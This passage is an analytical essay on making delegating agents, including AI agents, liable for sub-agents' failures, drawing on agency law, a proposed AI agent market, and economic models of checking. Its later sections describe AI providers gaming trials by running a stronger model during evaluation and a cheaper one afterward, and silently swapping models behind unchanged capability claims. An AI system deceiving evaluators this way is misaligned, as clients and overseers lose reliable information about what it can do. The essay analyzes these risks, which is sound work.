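# Making a delegating agent liable for the failures of the agents it hands work to

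## What it means to make a delegator liable

Under delegator liability, an agent that accepts a task and hands all or part of it to a second agent is penalized if the second agent fails. An agent here is a person, a firm or an AI system that acts for another party. Versions of the rule exist in the law of agency and, more recently, in proposals for markets where AI agents hire one another. The usual argument for the rule is that the threat of a penalty gives the first agent a reason to check beforehand whether the second agent can do the work.

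Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI purchasing agent to find a new supplier of pump valves. The purchasing agent is good at comparing prices and drafting orders but poor at judging whether a factory's safety paperwork is genuine, so it hands that check to another AI agent that sells supplier vetting. The vetting agent approves a supplier whose test certificates are forged. The valves leak, and replacing them costs the manufacturer $40,000. Who should pay?

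The manufacturer is the client here, the purchasing agent is the delegator, and the vetting agent is the sub-agent. "Penalty" means whatever the delegator loses because the sub-agent failed, whether damages, a fine, a forfeited deposit or damage to its reputation that loses it later work. AI agents increasingly delegate tasks to other agents, as Asor (2026) observes in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, a draft proposal for an internet standard.

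The vetting agent made the mistake, so it is the obvious candidate to pay, and ordinary agency law partly supports this. According to a textbook from Saylor Academy, an agent is personally liable for its wrongful acts and must reimburse a principal who had to pay for them, unless the principal authorised the conduct. But the manufacturer never picked the vetting agent and may not have known that there was one. The purchasing agent did pick it, had the best chance to look into it first, and presumably saved itself some effort by handing the work over. These are the reasons for making the delegator liable, even though it did none of the vetting itself.

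### Checking before, supervision after

The purchasing agent could have protected the manufacturer by checking the vetting agent or by supervising it. Checking is effort a delegator makes before delegating to learn whether a sub-agent is qualified. The purchasing agent could have looked up the vetting agent's record, or given it twenty old supplier files, including a few known forgeries, and counted how many forgeries it caught. Supervision is effort to watch or steer the sub-agent after delegating. The purchasing agent could have reread the vetting reports or contacted a sample of the approved factories.

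A delegator that expects to be penalized for failures will use whichever of the two kinds of effort prevents them more easily. If neither is easy, it may do the work itself or turn the task down. So a drop in failures after a penalty is introduced is not enough to show that delegators check more.

There is some reason to think that delegators must rely more on checking when the agents are AI systems. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the economics and common law of agency to AI systems, and sorts the traditional controls by when they mainly apply: incentives before delegation, monitoring during it, and enforcement afterwards. Kolt expects monitoring to be expensive for agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. He also argues that AI agents often fail because they lack the competence for an unfamiliar task, whereas the usual worry with human agents is motivation, as when a chief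 executive puts personal interests ahead of the shareholders'.

If that is right, fining the vetting agent does little about a forgery it cannot recognise. Fining the purchasing agent might do more, because it can switch to a different vetter. It would first have to know which vetters are competent, though, and Kolt notes that it can be hard to tell in advance whether a general-purpose AI assistant can handle a specialised business task. Checking takes work, and a delegator has little reason to do it if it loses nothing when the vetter fails.

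### Grounds for making the delegator pay

Strict liability makes the purchasing agent pay for the bad approval whether or not it was careless. Negligent selection makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care in choosing the vetting agent, so it would probably not be liable if it had run a sensible trial on old files. Vicarious liability, a legal rule most familiar from employment, makes one party liable for another's wrongs regardless of its own fault.

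Strict and vicarious liability are easily confused because both apply no matter how carefully the delegator chose the sub-agent. They differ when the sub-agent fails without doing anything wrong. If the forgery was good enough to fool any competent vetter, the vetting agent may have committed no wrong for the purchasing agent to answer for, in which case a vicarious claim would fail. Under strict liability for failures, the purchasing agent would still have to pay.

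### The subagent rule in agency law

The idea that a delegator answers for its sub-agent is much older than AI agents. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (American Law Institute, 2006), taken from an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the "principal", here the client) agrees that another will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other agrees to do so. Section 3.15, as quoted by Kolt, defines a subagent as a person whom the agent appoints to do what the agent had agreed to do for the principal, and "for whose conduct the appointing agent is responsible to the principal". The quoted wording does not make this responsibility depend on whether the agent chose the subagent badly.

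An agent that is liable for its subagents still needs authority to appoint them. According to Kolt, the common law typically lets an agent appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes, from something the client has said or done, that the client consents, or if it must protect the client's interests in an emergency and cannot reach the client. A purchasing agent that delegated the vetting against instructions would therefore be in the wrong even before any valve leaked.

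The rule also makes the delegator liable to the client, but not necessarily to outsiders. Under California Civil Code § 2351, the original agent is not responsible to third persons for the acts of a lawfully appointed sub-agent. If a leaking valve injured a visitor to the plant, the manufacturer might have a claim against its purchasing agent for what the vetting agent did, but in California the visitor would have no such claim.

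These rules apply only to agents that are persons. The Restatement allows individuals, organisations, government bodies and other entities with legal capacity to serve as principals or agents, and software is none of these. A court that applied section 3.15 to the valve case would have to identify the people or companies that run each AI agent.

### Baxi's rule for AI agents

Rahul Baxi's *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) applies the idea to a market in which AI agents take contracts, hold balances and pay penalties. Besides being able to do the work, an agent must first undergo audits of its robustness, which test whether it follows its instructions, resists fabricated claims, and continues to behave ethically under pressure. Its weakest result sets its tier, which determines which contracts it may accept and how much it may have at stake in penalties at any one time. Each contract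 has a minimum tier, a reward for success and a penalty for failure.

Definition 13 of the paper allows an agent to delegate under such a contract on three conditions:

- the sub-agent holds its own certification for the task;
- the delegator is liable for the sub-agent's violations;
- the delegation goes on record.

A further definition applies the certification test to chains of agents.

In the valve case, the vetting agent would need a sufficient tier of its own, even though the purchasing agent has a high one. Otherwise, a well-certified agent could collect demanding contracts and pass them to cheap agents that would not qualify for them.

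The record matters because liability has little effect if the delegator can deny having delegated. Some records don't prevent this. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, another draft internet standard, point out a weakness in an existing way of logging delegation on the web. The log identifies each actor in a chain, but an authorisation server writes the entry alone, without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent, so a purchasing agent could dispute it.

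The liability condition includes no test of carelessness, so it is most naturally read as strict liability. The conditions also omit the client's consent, which comes first in agency law.

The sub-agent's certificate doesn't show whether it can do the job, because Baxi's tiers depend on robustness and, by design, not on capability. A vetting agent could follow instructions to the letter, refuse to believe invented authorities, and still know nothing about valve test certificates. Certification would keep out fragile agents, but somebody would still have to check whether the agent can do the particular job. Of the three conditions, only liability gives the delegator a reason to check.

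### What the proposal leaves unproved

The penalty may not give the delegator enough reason to check. Baxi asserts in a single sentence that liability motivates the delegator to check. This is plausible, but the paper's formal results don't support it because they concern something else.

The relevant piece of mathematics is the function that gives an agent's expected profit:

$$\text{expected profit} = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \frac{D_k \, \bar{r}_k}{N_k}$$

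Here $t$ is the agent's tier, which its robustness scores determine. The sum runs over every tier $k$ up to $t$, because an agent also qualifies for all the tiers below its own. In each tier the agent receives an equal share of the business, which is the demand $D_k$ times the average reward $\bar{r}_k$, divided by the number of qualified agents $N_k$. The formula has no term for penalties, failed tasks or delegation, so under it a purchasing agent earns the same whether it hands every file to the first certified agent it finds or tests its vetters with known forgeries.

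Baxi uses the function to prove that an agent gains more by improving its weakest robustness score than by becoming more capable. The proof starts from the fact that capability does not affect an agent's tier and so brings no return. By the same reasoning, checking a sub-agent brings no return, because it does not affect the delegator's tier either. Since checking also has a cost, a profit-maximising agent in this model would never do it. This does not refute the delegation rule, because the model omits the penalty that is meant to make delegators check. But it does mean that the theorem, which concerns an agent's investment in its own robustness, does not support the rule.

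Baxi caps the penalties that an agent of a given tier can have at stake, and one of the paper's main results is that this bounds what any agent can lose. The paper does not settle whether delegated tasks count toward the delegator's cap. If they do, the purchasing agent can delegate only tasks whose combined penalties fit under its own cap. If they don't, it can accept and hand out any number of tasks, and could owe more than the bound.

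The proposal's demonstration code places the whole penalty on the agent that accepts the contract. That agent deposits the penalty in advance with *CGAEEscrow*, the program that holds the money for each contract, and the full amount counts against the agent's own cap. The program stores one assigned agent per contract and has no field for a sub-agent, so a vetting agent could be working on a hundred delegated tasks with nothing of its own at stake in the escrow. When a task fails, the client gets back the reward it had set aside, but the escrow keeps the forfeited penalty, which makes the penalty more like a fine than like damages. This doesn't change the delegator's incentive, which depends on what it loses, but it matters a great deal to a manufacturer that is $40,000 out of pocket. The Restatement's rule has a different emphasis, since it makes the agent responsible *to the principal*.

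The paper leaves how to collect penalties to future work and lists deposits of computing resources, public audit histories and escrow as candidates. It also assumes that a machine can verify whether a task met its terms. Supplier vetting fits that assumption badly, because a program can confirm that a vetting report has the required sections, but the forged certificates may come to light only when the valves leak, months after the contract has closed. For tasks that machines can only partly verify, Baxi suggests that a human might co-sign and accept liability for what the machines can't verify. The penalty for that part would then fall on the human instead of the delegating agent.

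Baxi reports no test of the delegation rule and names simulation as a next step. The later demonstrations include delegation but cannot show whether a penalty makes a delegator check its sub-agents. In *Live Simulation Runner*, a program that has real language models carry out contracts, an agent that has accepted a contract delegates it at random, with a default probability of 30 percent. The program then normally picks the sub-agent at random from those with a high enough tier. Agents cast as adversaries get the lowest-tier candidate instead, so that the demonstration can show the gate blocking them. The delegator remains liable, as the rule requires, but no agent decides whether to investigate a sub-agent, and a larger penalty would not change how the program picks one. The default settings also top up any agent whose balance falls too low, so a delegator can keep operating despite repeated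 penalties.

After a delegated task, this code uses the sub-agent's result to update the *delegator's* robustness scores, which would matter if anyone built on it. The scores rise by at most 0.01 when the output meets the contract's terms and fall by at most 0.015 when it does not. The decrease is a penalty, since a lower score can make the delegator lose its tier. The increase is stranger, because an agent that always hires excellent sub-agents would improve its own certification through work it never did, and the next delegator to rely on that certificate would be judging the agent by its sub-agents' performance.

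The published demonstrations show that a programmer can write the liability rule into a working system, but they contain no evidence about how a delegator would behave under it. *Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy (CGAE)*, by the developer account rb125, reports a run of twelve rounds with five agents, in which the system verified 22 tasks and allowed four delegations. The report covers each of the paper's theorems, but not whether any of the four delegators checked anything or was penalized for any failure. In *CGAE Server*, rb125 explains that the simulation in a related version of the demonstration subtracts penalties in its internal accounts but takes no tokens back from an agent's wallet.

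The valve case leaves several questions open. How large must the penalty be, relative to the cost of testing a vetting agent on old files, for the purchasing agent to run the test? Should a purchasing agent that ran the test and chose sensibly still pay when the vetter misses a forgery? What happens to the incentive if the purchasing agent does not have $40,000, or if the vetting agent has promised to repay it, or has passed the files to another agent without saying so? Do people and firms, who have long lived under rules of this kind, choose more carefully because of them? And when the delegator is a piece of software and the loss falls on an account or on the company behind it, what would make that loss affect the software's choice of sub-agent?

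## How a penalty makes checking worth its cost

The purchasing agent in the valve case has a financial reason to test a vetting agent only if the test costs less than the penalties it avoids. That depends on the size of the penalty, how many vetters are incompetent, how much worse they perform, and how often anyone notices a failure. In a small model of how these quantities combine, the delegator minimises its expected costs, pays for every failure that is discovered, even if it chose carefully, and always has enough money to pay.

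### The condition for checking

Suppose many vetting agents offer the same service at the same fee, and a share $q$ of them is unqualified. A qualified vetter fails at the task with probability $g$, and an unqualified one with a higher probability $b$. The purchasing agent can't tell which kind a candidate is unless it pays $c$ for a check, which is always accurate. If the vetter it hires fails, someone detects the failure with probability $d$, and the purchasing agent then pays a penalty $L$.

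A purchasing agent that hires without checking has an expected penalty of

$$dL\,[(1-q)g + qb] = dL\,[g + q(b-g)]$$

If it checks candidates one after another and hires the first qualified one, its expected penalty falls to $dLg$. Checking therefore saves $dLq(b-g)$. Each check turns up a qualified candidate with probability $1-q$, so the search takes $1/(1-q)$ checks on average and costs $c/(1-q)$. Checking pays when

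$$dLq(b-g) > \frac{c}{1-q}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-q$ makes the condition easier to interpret:

$$dL(b-g)\,q(1-q) > c$$

A check does some good only if the candidate is unqualified, which has probability $q$, and its replacement is qualified, which has probability $1-q$. After a rejection the purchasing agent is back where it started, with the same odds and the same costs. So if one check is worth making, it will keep checking until a candidate passes. Solving for $L$ gives the smallest penalty that induces checking:

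$$L_{\min} = \frac{c}{d\,(b-g)\,q(1-q)}$$

### An example with invented numbers

In this hypothetical example, a fifth of the vetters are unqualified. Qualified vetters fail 2 percent of the time and unqualified ones 30 percent. A check costs $150, the penalty is $10,000, and every failure is discovered.

Checking lowers the chance of failure from 7.6 percent to 2 percent, which cuts the purchasing agent's expected penalty from $760 to $200, a saving of $560. The search takes 1.25 checks on average and costs $187.50, so the agent's net saving is $372.50.

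A penalty below about $3,348 would not make the purchasing agent check, so it would have no effect on whom the agent hires. With a penalty of $3,000, the agent would lose an average of $228 per delegation and still hire blindly, because checking would save it only $168, less than the check costs. A client that saw delegators regularly paying penalties could easily conclude, wrongly, that the rule was working.

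The smallest effective penalty doubles to about $6,696 if only half of all failures come to light, and rises to about $33,500 if only a tenth do. Supplier vetting could well be near the lower rate, since a forged certificate may go unnoticed for as long as the valves hold. Baxi doesn't derive a size for the penalty, so nothing in the proposal ensures that it is large enough to be effective.

### What certification does to the incentive

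Baxi's rule also requires certification, which makes liability less likely to lead the purchasing agent to check. Suppose certification removes most of the unqualified vetters, cutting their share of candidates from 20 percent to 2 percent. A check would then seldom find one, and the smallest penalty that makes checking worthwhile would rise to about $27,300. With a penalty of $10,000, checking would cost about $153 and save $56, so the purchasing agent would hire the first certified vetter it finds.

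| Situation, with a $10,000 penalty | Chance of failure | Expected penalty | Expected cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificates, no checking | 7.6% | $760 | $0 | $760 |
| No certificates, checking | 2.0% | $200 | $187.50 | $387.50 |
| Accurate certificates, no checking | 2.56% | $256 | $0 | $256 |
| Accurate certificates, checking | 2.0% | $200 | $153 | $353 |

The purchasing agent can stop checking here without net harm, as long as the certificates are accurate and a failure costs the client no more than the $10,000 penalty. Failures become slightly more common than when the agent checked uncertified vetters, but the savings on checks exceed the cost of the extra failures.

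A $10,000 penalty is too low if the client's loss is $40,000, as in the valve case, because the purchasing agent would skip a $153 check that prevents $224 of expected loss. Raising the penalty to $40,000 would make the check worth its cost to the agent. But Baxi's proposal caps an agent's combined penalties, and the cap could be lower than the penalty needed.

Outdated certificates are a more serious danger. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, an analysis of how AI agents advertise their skills to one another, notes that a provider can silently swap the model behind an unchanged advertisement. Suppose enough providers do this that a fifth of certified vetters are again unqualified, while delegators still believe the figure is 2 percent. They will not check, and 7.6 percent of tasks will fail. Without certificates, they would check, and only 2 percent would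 fail. A delegator would also be slow to discover the problem. In fifty delegations it would expect one or two failures if the certificates were sound and about four if they were not, and luck could easily produce that difference.

Baxi has several defences against stale certificates. A change to an agent's weights or architecture voids its certificate, random re-audits become more likely over time, and the robustness scores decay exponentially until the agent renews them. (An exponential falls fastest at the start, although Baxi describes this decay as slow at first and then accelerating.) These measures would catch a swapped model, but they would help less if forgers adopted a new template, because the vetting agent's weights would be the same and the audits do not test knowledge of valve certificates.

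Certificates can also be wrong about many agents at once. Mittal points out that agents built from similar training data and prompts often make the same mistakes on the same tasks. If a certifier's test misses a flaw in a widely used base model, every vetter built on that model passes, and a delegator gains nothing by switching between them. Checks by even a few delegators might expose the flaw, but a delegator's penalty depends only on its own failures, so it doesn't reward the delegator for warning others. Delegators will therefore check certified agents less than is best for the market, even when each faces a penalty equal to its own client's loss.

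Baxi tries to guard against shared error by having at least three evaluator models of different designs score each audit, and by replacing evaluators that agree too closely. But Baxi assumes that the evaluators are independent. The evaluators in Baxi's earlier work showed substantial agreement, but they would also agree if they all had the same blind spot. Mittal suggests that certifiers publish tests that others can rerun and post a bond that they lose if a rerun shows inflated results. Mittal acknowledges that this would catch fabricated results more reliably than it would catch badly chosen tests.

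### How much checking is enough

So far a check has been all or nothing, but real checks come in degrees. A trial on two hundred old files reveals more about a vetter than a trial on twenty, and costs more. Let $x$ be the total amount the delegator spends on checking, $p(x)$ the probability that the sub-agent it ends up with fails, and $H$ the client's loss from a failure. The delegator and the client together bear an expected cost of

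$$x + p(x)H$$

The delegator on its own minimises

$$x + p(x)\,dL$$

If $L = H/d$, then $dL = H$ and the two expressions are the same for every $x$. The delegator therefore chooses the amount of checking that minimises the combined cost. At that amount, the last dollar spent on checking prevents one dollar of expected loss. Whoever sets the penalty needs to know only the client's loss and the chance of detection, not what checks are available or how well they work.

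The result applies the standard economic model of accidents. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Steven Shavell assumes that a party that can cause harm minimises the cost of its precautions plus its expected liability, so liability equal to the harm leads it to take the best level of care. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Shavell extends the analysis to finding out how large a risk is, which is closer to what a delegator does when it checks. Strict liability also produces the socially best amount of effort in that case.

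Dividing the loss by the chance of detection comes from the literature on punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) adds that this reasoning does not require outrageous behavior. It can therefore justify a penalty above the loss for a delegator that hires a vetter without testing it first, which is hardly outrageous, if failures often go undetected.

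A numerical example shows what happens when the penalty is the wrong size. Suppose the chance of failure is $p(x) = 0.02 + 0.056\,e^{-x/100}$, where $x$ is the amount spent on checking, in dollars. The chance is 7.6 percent with no checking, as in the earlier example, and falls gradually towards 2 percent as checking increases. The client again loses $10,000 if the work fails.

| Penalty × chance of detection | Delegator's spending on checks | Chance of failure | Checks plus expected loss |
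|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $103 | 4.0% | $503 |
| $10,000 | $172 | 3.0% | $472 |
| $40,000 | $311 | 2.25% | $536 |

The top row shows the effect of a $10,000 penalty when half of all failures go undetected. Doubling the penalty to $20,000 moves the delegator to the middle row. In the bottom row, the delegator spends another $139 on checks to prevent $75 of expected loss. The extra checks make sense for the delegator because it is avoiding a larger penalty, but they leave the client and the delegator worse off in total.

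### Penalties that are too large

An excessive penalty can lead the delegator to turn down worthwhile tasks as well as waste money on checking. In the example where a check is all or nothing, suppose the purchasing agent has $500 left from the client's payment after paying the vetter's fee. Careful selection costs it $187.50, and 2 percent of its hires still fail, so it breaks even at a penalty of $15,625 per failure. At $20,000, it expects to spend $587.50 on checks and penalties and declines the job, even though the checks and the client's expected loss together come to only $387.50.

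The deal might still go ahead at a higher price. If the client receives the penalty, it will be willing to pay more for the service, since a failure would overcompensate it. But the demonstration code for Baxi's proposal keeps forfeited penalties in escrow, which gives the client no such reason to pay more. Even a penalty equal to the loss then deters too many tasks, because the same expected loss is counted twice. The client will pay less for the service because it bears the loss itself, and the delegator will charge more to cover the penalty.

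Alternatively, the purchasing agent could do the vetting itself. If this costs the same as the vetter's fee but fails 5 percent of the time, and the agent owes $10,000 for its own failures, its expected penalty is $500. If it owes $20,000 when a sub-agent fails, delegating costs it $587.50 in checks and expected penalties, so it keeps the work and the failure rate rises from 2 to 5 percent. It does so because the two penalties differ. If it owed $20,000 in both cases, doing the work itself would cost it $1,000 in expected penalties, and it would delegate. A rule that makes delegators liable should therefore penalise a failure equally whoever did the work. Failures should also be equally likely to be detected, since a delegator that can conceal its own failures more easily than a sub-agent's has a similar reason to keep work it does badly.

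### Candidates, replacements and blame

The threshold formula also shows that penalties can produce checking only if candidates differ. The product $q(1-q)$ is largest when half of them are unqualified and shrinks towards zero as that share approaches 0 or 100 percent. In the example, the smallest effective penalty is about $2,143 when half the vetters are unqualified, and about $27,300 when either 2 percent or 98 percent are. When 98 percent are unqualified, looking for a good vetter is nearly hopeless, and a delegator that hires without checking will see 29 percent of its tasks fail.

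Mittal explains why markets for AI agents might drift toward unreliable providers. Current protocols let an agent list a skill but not how reliably it performs it, so careful and careless providers advertise themselves in the same way. In Mittal's model, providers that cannot demonstrate their reliability stop investing in it. In an accompanying simulation, half of the providers invest in reliability at the start, and almost none do within a few rounds. When faking competence costs one and a half times what it gains, the share that invests settles at 58 percent instead. Mittal stipulated the reliabilities and costs, so these figures illustrate the argument but are not evidence about real markets. If the argument is right, a penalty introduced early could do more than the same penalty introduced late, because delegators would still find good vetters to choose from, and choosing them would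 give those vetters a reason to keep vetting well.

The delegator also needs an alternative when a candidate fails the check. Replacement is free in the model, which is often unrealistic. Zhang, Aydin and Parker (2019), in *Social Responsibility Auditing in Supply Chain Networks*, study a buyer that suffers damages if a supplier's violation becomes public. When a supplier fails an audit, the buyer must either drop it or pay to fix the problem. Both are costly, which can make it worthwhile for the buyer to stop auditing partway and proceed with suppliers it has not examined. In the vetting example, adding a replacement cost of $1,000 for delay and new integration work raises the smallest effective penalty from about $3,348 to about $7,813.

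Some sub-agents' failures may be more likely to be detected than others'. A good vetter might report its own mistakes, while a bad one might commit what Mittal calls a "confident-wrong" failure, a fluent and well-formed answer that is false and carries no sign of doubt. Suppose the client learns of every failure by a qualified vetter but only one in twenty by an unqualified one. The delegator then pays the penalty on 2 percent of the tasks it gives to qualified vetters and 1.5 percent of those it gives to unqualified ones, so it prefers the unqualified ones. Multiplying the penalty to make up for poor detection would strengthen that preference. A better way of finding unreported failures would help, such as having the client inspect a random sample of approvals.

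Someone must also determine who caused the failure. Holding the delegator liable for the whole task has a practical advantage, because the client doesn't need to know whether the delegator or the sub-agent made the mistake. But the failure may also come from the client's own instructions or from another contractor. Penalizing the delegator for such failures, however well it chose its sub-agents, makes delegation more expensive without giving it more reason to check. A delegator that can't tell which of its sub-agents failed also won't learn which ones to avoid.

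Automated attribution is improving but was still poor in the published tests. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Its best method identified the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time and the decisive step 14.2 percent. On the same collection, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the decisive step in 44.8 percent of cases when the logs averaged about nine steps, and in 20.7 percent when they averaged about fifty-two. Those figures are averages over six models released in 2025, and newer models may well do better. But the method is given the correct answer to the task, which a client in a dispute might not have.

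One of Wang and colleagues' cases shows why it can be hard even for a person to decide which agent is at fault. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, the coordinating agent passed them on without checking, and a third agent made up a solution from them. The method identified the third agent's step as the decisive error because correcting it would have done the most to reverse the failure. This is a sensible way to debug a system, but using it to assign liability would overlook the coordinator, whose carelessness a delegator's penalty is meant to discourage. Wang and colleagues caution against using the method to assign accountability automatically.

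*RAILS* (2026), a proposed clearing system for commerce between AI agents, deals with this by recording each delegation. Both agents sign a new obligation whenever work changes hands, and the delegator's permanent record includes whom it chose and on what terms, along with its own performance. The coordinator's choice would then count against it even if another agent made the decisive mistake.

### Checks that a sub-agent can fool

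The model's least realistic assumption is probably that a check reveals the truth. Suppose instead that an unqualified candidate passes with probability $f$. Working through the same steps, the condition for checking becomes

$$dL(b-g)\,q(1-q)(1-f) > c$$

A check that misses half the unqualified candidates therefore doubles the smallest effective penalty, just as missing half the failures does. It also achieves less when the delegator uses it. In the example, 11 percent of the vetters that pass would still be unqualified, and about 5 percent of tasks would fail.

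Factory inspections show how a check can lose accuracy. *Motivating Supplier Social Responsibility under Incomplete Visibility*, by Kraft, Valdés and Zheng, describes an audit report as only a snapshot of a supplier's practices. The operations researcher Hau Lee warns in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2016) that suppliers can improve conditions just long enough to obtain a certificate. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid them instead of the buyer, and also when the audit team had visited that supplier before. Cleaner factories might account for some of this. Even so, a client that wants its delegator to check properly has reason to ask who paid for the check.

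So far $f$ has been a fixed number, but a supplier that expects an audit can raise $f$ by spending money on concealment, and this can reverse the incentive. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) models a buyer whose brand suffers if a supplier causes serious harm, such as a deadly factory fire. The damage to the brand corresponds to the delegator's penalty. The buyer decides how hard to audit, while the supplier decides how much to spend on safety and how much on hiding its problems. Newswise's *Covering Bangladesh Cambodia Factory Fires*, a report on an earlier version of the paper, lists methods of concealment, including software that produces two sets of records, hidden wastewater pipes, and employees coached by the owner.

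The logic is visible in a simplified version of the model. Let $a$ be the probability that the buyer audits thoroughly, $y$ the probability that the factory is safe, and $h$ the probability that the supplier's concealment works if it is not. The supplier passes with probability

$$1 - a(1-y)(1-h)$$

Extra safety helps the supplier pass an audit only when its concealment would have failed, so the benefit of extra safety is proportional to $a(1-h)$. More auditing raises this benefit directly, but it also raises the benefit of hiding, which is proportional to $a(1-y)$. As the supplier hides more, $1-h$ shrinks and extra safety does less to help it pass. If hiding works well enough, this indirect effect outweighs the direct one, and more auditing lowers the benefit of extra safety.

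Suppose passing is worth 1 to the supplier, safety costs it $y^2$ and hiding costs it $h^2/2$. When the buyer raises the chance of a thorough audit from 25 to 50 percent, the chance that the factory is safe rises from 10 to 14 percent. When the buyer raises it further to 90 percent, the chance that the factory is safe falls to 8 percent, and the chance that concealment works rises from 43 to 83 percent. The chance that the buyer ends up buying from an unsafe factory rises from 61 to 78 percent. The share of audits that the supplier passes also rises, from 76 to 86 percent, so the extra auditing looks successful when judged by the pass rate.

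In this version, auditing starts to backfire once hiding works more than half the time. The version of *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* published in 2016 gives a similar condition for the full model, where auditing backfires if the supplier is likely to succeed in hiding information from the auditor. A larger penalty gives the buyer more to gain from auditing, so the penalty can make the factories less safe if the market is already in the range where auditing backfires. How often that happens is uncertain, because the paper has only anecdotal evidence that real markets are in this range.

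The obvious remedies are not reliable either. The Newswise report recommends making concealment more costly and penalising suppliers, but the published paper warns that penalising a supplier for causing harm, or for trying to deceive the auditor, can also backfire. It finds that when auditing backfires, a lower price leads the supplier to take more care, because the supplier has less to gain from passing by deception. Lee advises nearly the opposite, that buyers avoid squeezing suppliers so hard that they save money at their workers' expense. The two can both be right, because a factory that hides its problems well may respond as the model predicts, while an honest one that is short of money may have nothing to cut except safety.

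An AI vetting agent's provider faces much the same choice as the factory owner. It can pay for a model that is better at spotting forgeries, or it can run an expensive model during trials and a cheap one afterwards. The purchasing agent could respond by mixing known forgeries in with the real files after hiring the vetter, so the provider cannot tell a trial from a job. This would be supervision instead of checking, but it reduces the same expected penalty. A delegator that expects its sub-agents to game a trial will put more of its effort into supervision.

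## Liability for every failure or only for a careless choice

The model so far assumes strict liability. A negligent selection rule would instead excuse a delegator that chose with reasonable care. This seems fairer to a delegator that did all it could, and it can also give delegators a stronger reason to check the agents they choose than strict liability does.

In the earlier example with a $10,000 penalty, an agent that hires without checking expects to pay $760 per job under either rule, if a court holds it liable for every failure that follows a careless choice. Spending $187.50 on checks cuts the expected penalty to $200 under strict liability and to zero under negligent selection. The smallest penalty that makes checking worthwhile is therefore about $3,348 under strict liability and $2,467 under negligent selection.

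This advantage disappears if the court also requires proof that the carelessness caused the failure, because some failures would have happened even with a qualified vetter. If the court could identify exactly which failures the carelessness caused, the careless agent would expect to pay $560, the same amount that checking saves under strict liability.

### Precautions that a court cannot see

A delegator that is liable only for carelessness has no reason to take precautions that a court can't check. Suppose a court can confirm that the purchasing agent tested its vetter on twenty old files, but can't tell whether the forgeries among them resembled those now in circulation. Using up-to-date forgeries would cost another $50 and cut the chance of failure from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is worth $100 to a client that stands to lose $10,000. Under strict liability, the agent spends the $50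 because this saves it $100 in expected penalties, but under negligent selection it doesn't, because testing with the old forgeries is enough to avoid liability.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compare the two kinds of rule for companies whose employees break the law, and extend their conclusions to any principal and agent. They count screening recruits as prevention, and this is close to what a delegator does when it checks an agent before handing it work. For prevention they usually prefer strict liability, because the company knows much more than a court about which measures work, and strict liability leads it to use that knowledge without anyone having to explain it to a judge.

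The two rules also affect whether a delegator hands work over. Suppose the purchasing agent could do the vetting itself for what a vetter would charge, would fail 3 percent of the time, and always owes $10,000 for its own failures. Keeping the work costs it $300 in expected penalties. Delegating carefully costs it $387.50 under strict liability, so it keeps the work. Under negligent selection, delegating carefully costs it only the $187.50 for checks, so it delegates. The total cost of the checks and the expected loss is still $387.50, but the client bears the $200 expected loss.

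A client that understands this can offer less for delegated work, which removes some of the distortion, but a stranger injured by a leaking valve is not paying for the work and so has no price to adjust. Strict liability's effect on how much work gets delegated therefore matters most when the harm falls on outsiders.

### What the court has to know

Negligent selection works well only if the court requires the right amount of care. In the earlier example where the amount of checking can vary, it is best to spend $172 on checks when a failure costs the client $10,000. The table below shows what happens if the court sets a different standard, excuses any delegator that meets it, and makes the others pay $10,000 per failure.

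| Spending the court requires | Spending the delegator chooses | Chance of failure | Checks plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | 5.4% | $590 |
| $172 | $172 | 3.0% | $472 |
| $400 | $400 | 2.1% | $610 |
| $600 | $172 | 3.0% | $472 |

If the court sets the standard too low, the delegator does only what the standard requires, because that removes all liability. If the court sets it much too high, the delegator still meets it up to about $472, because that is cheaper than checking less and paying for failures. Above that amount, it ignores the standard, spends $172 on checks and pays when its vetter fails, as it would under strict liability. Under strict liability, the delegator spends $172 whatever the court believes about checks.

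A court applying strict liability has to establish that the delegated task failed and how much harm the failure caused. If some failures go undetected, it also has to estimate the chance of detection. Arlen and Kraakman warn that hindsight distorts this estimate, because a failure seems to have been easy to detect once someone has detected it.

Negligent selection requires the court to find out what the delegator checked, what else it could have checked, and what those further checks would have cost and prevented. But Arlen and Kraakman point out that the court need not work out the ideal amount of care, only whether one more measure would have been worth its cost. The answer is often obvious, as when the purchasing agent never looked up the vetter's record. A rule that excuses careful delegators may also bring fewer cases to court, although each one takes more work.

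The harder problem is telling real care from the appearance of it. *Organizational Misconduct*, a critique of rules that judge companies by their internal compliance programmes, argues that courts know too little about how well such programmes work, so companies adopt largely cosmetic ones that reduce their liability without reducing misconduct. A purchasing agent could do the same by giving every vetter a trial that nearly all pass and keeping the results as evidence of care.

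### Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II

American freight brokers delegate work to others and may now face negligent selection claims across the country. A seller of goods asks a broker to arrange transport, and the broker hires a trucking company, known as a carrier. About 28,000 brokers arrange roughly a third of US freight, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). A broker earns the difference between what the seller pays and what the carrier charges, so it has a reason to prefer cheap carriers.

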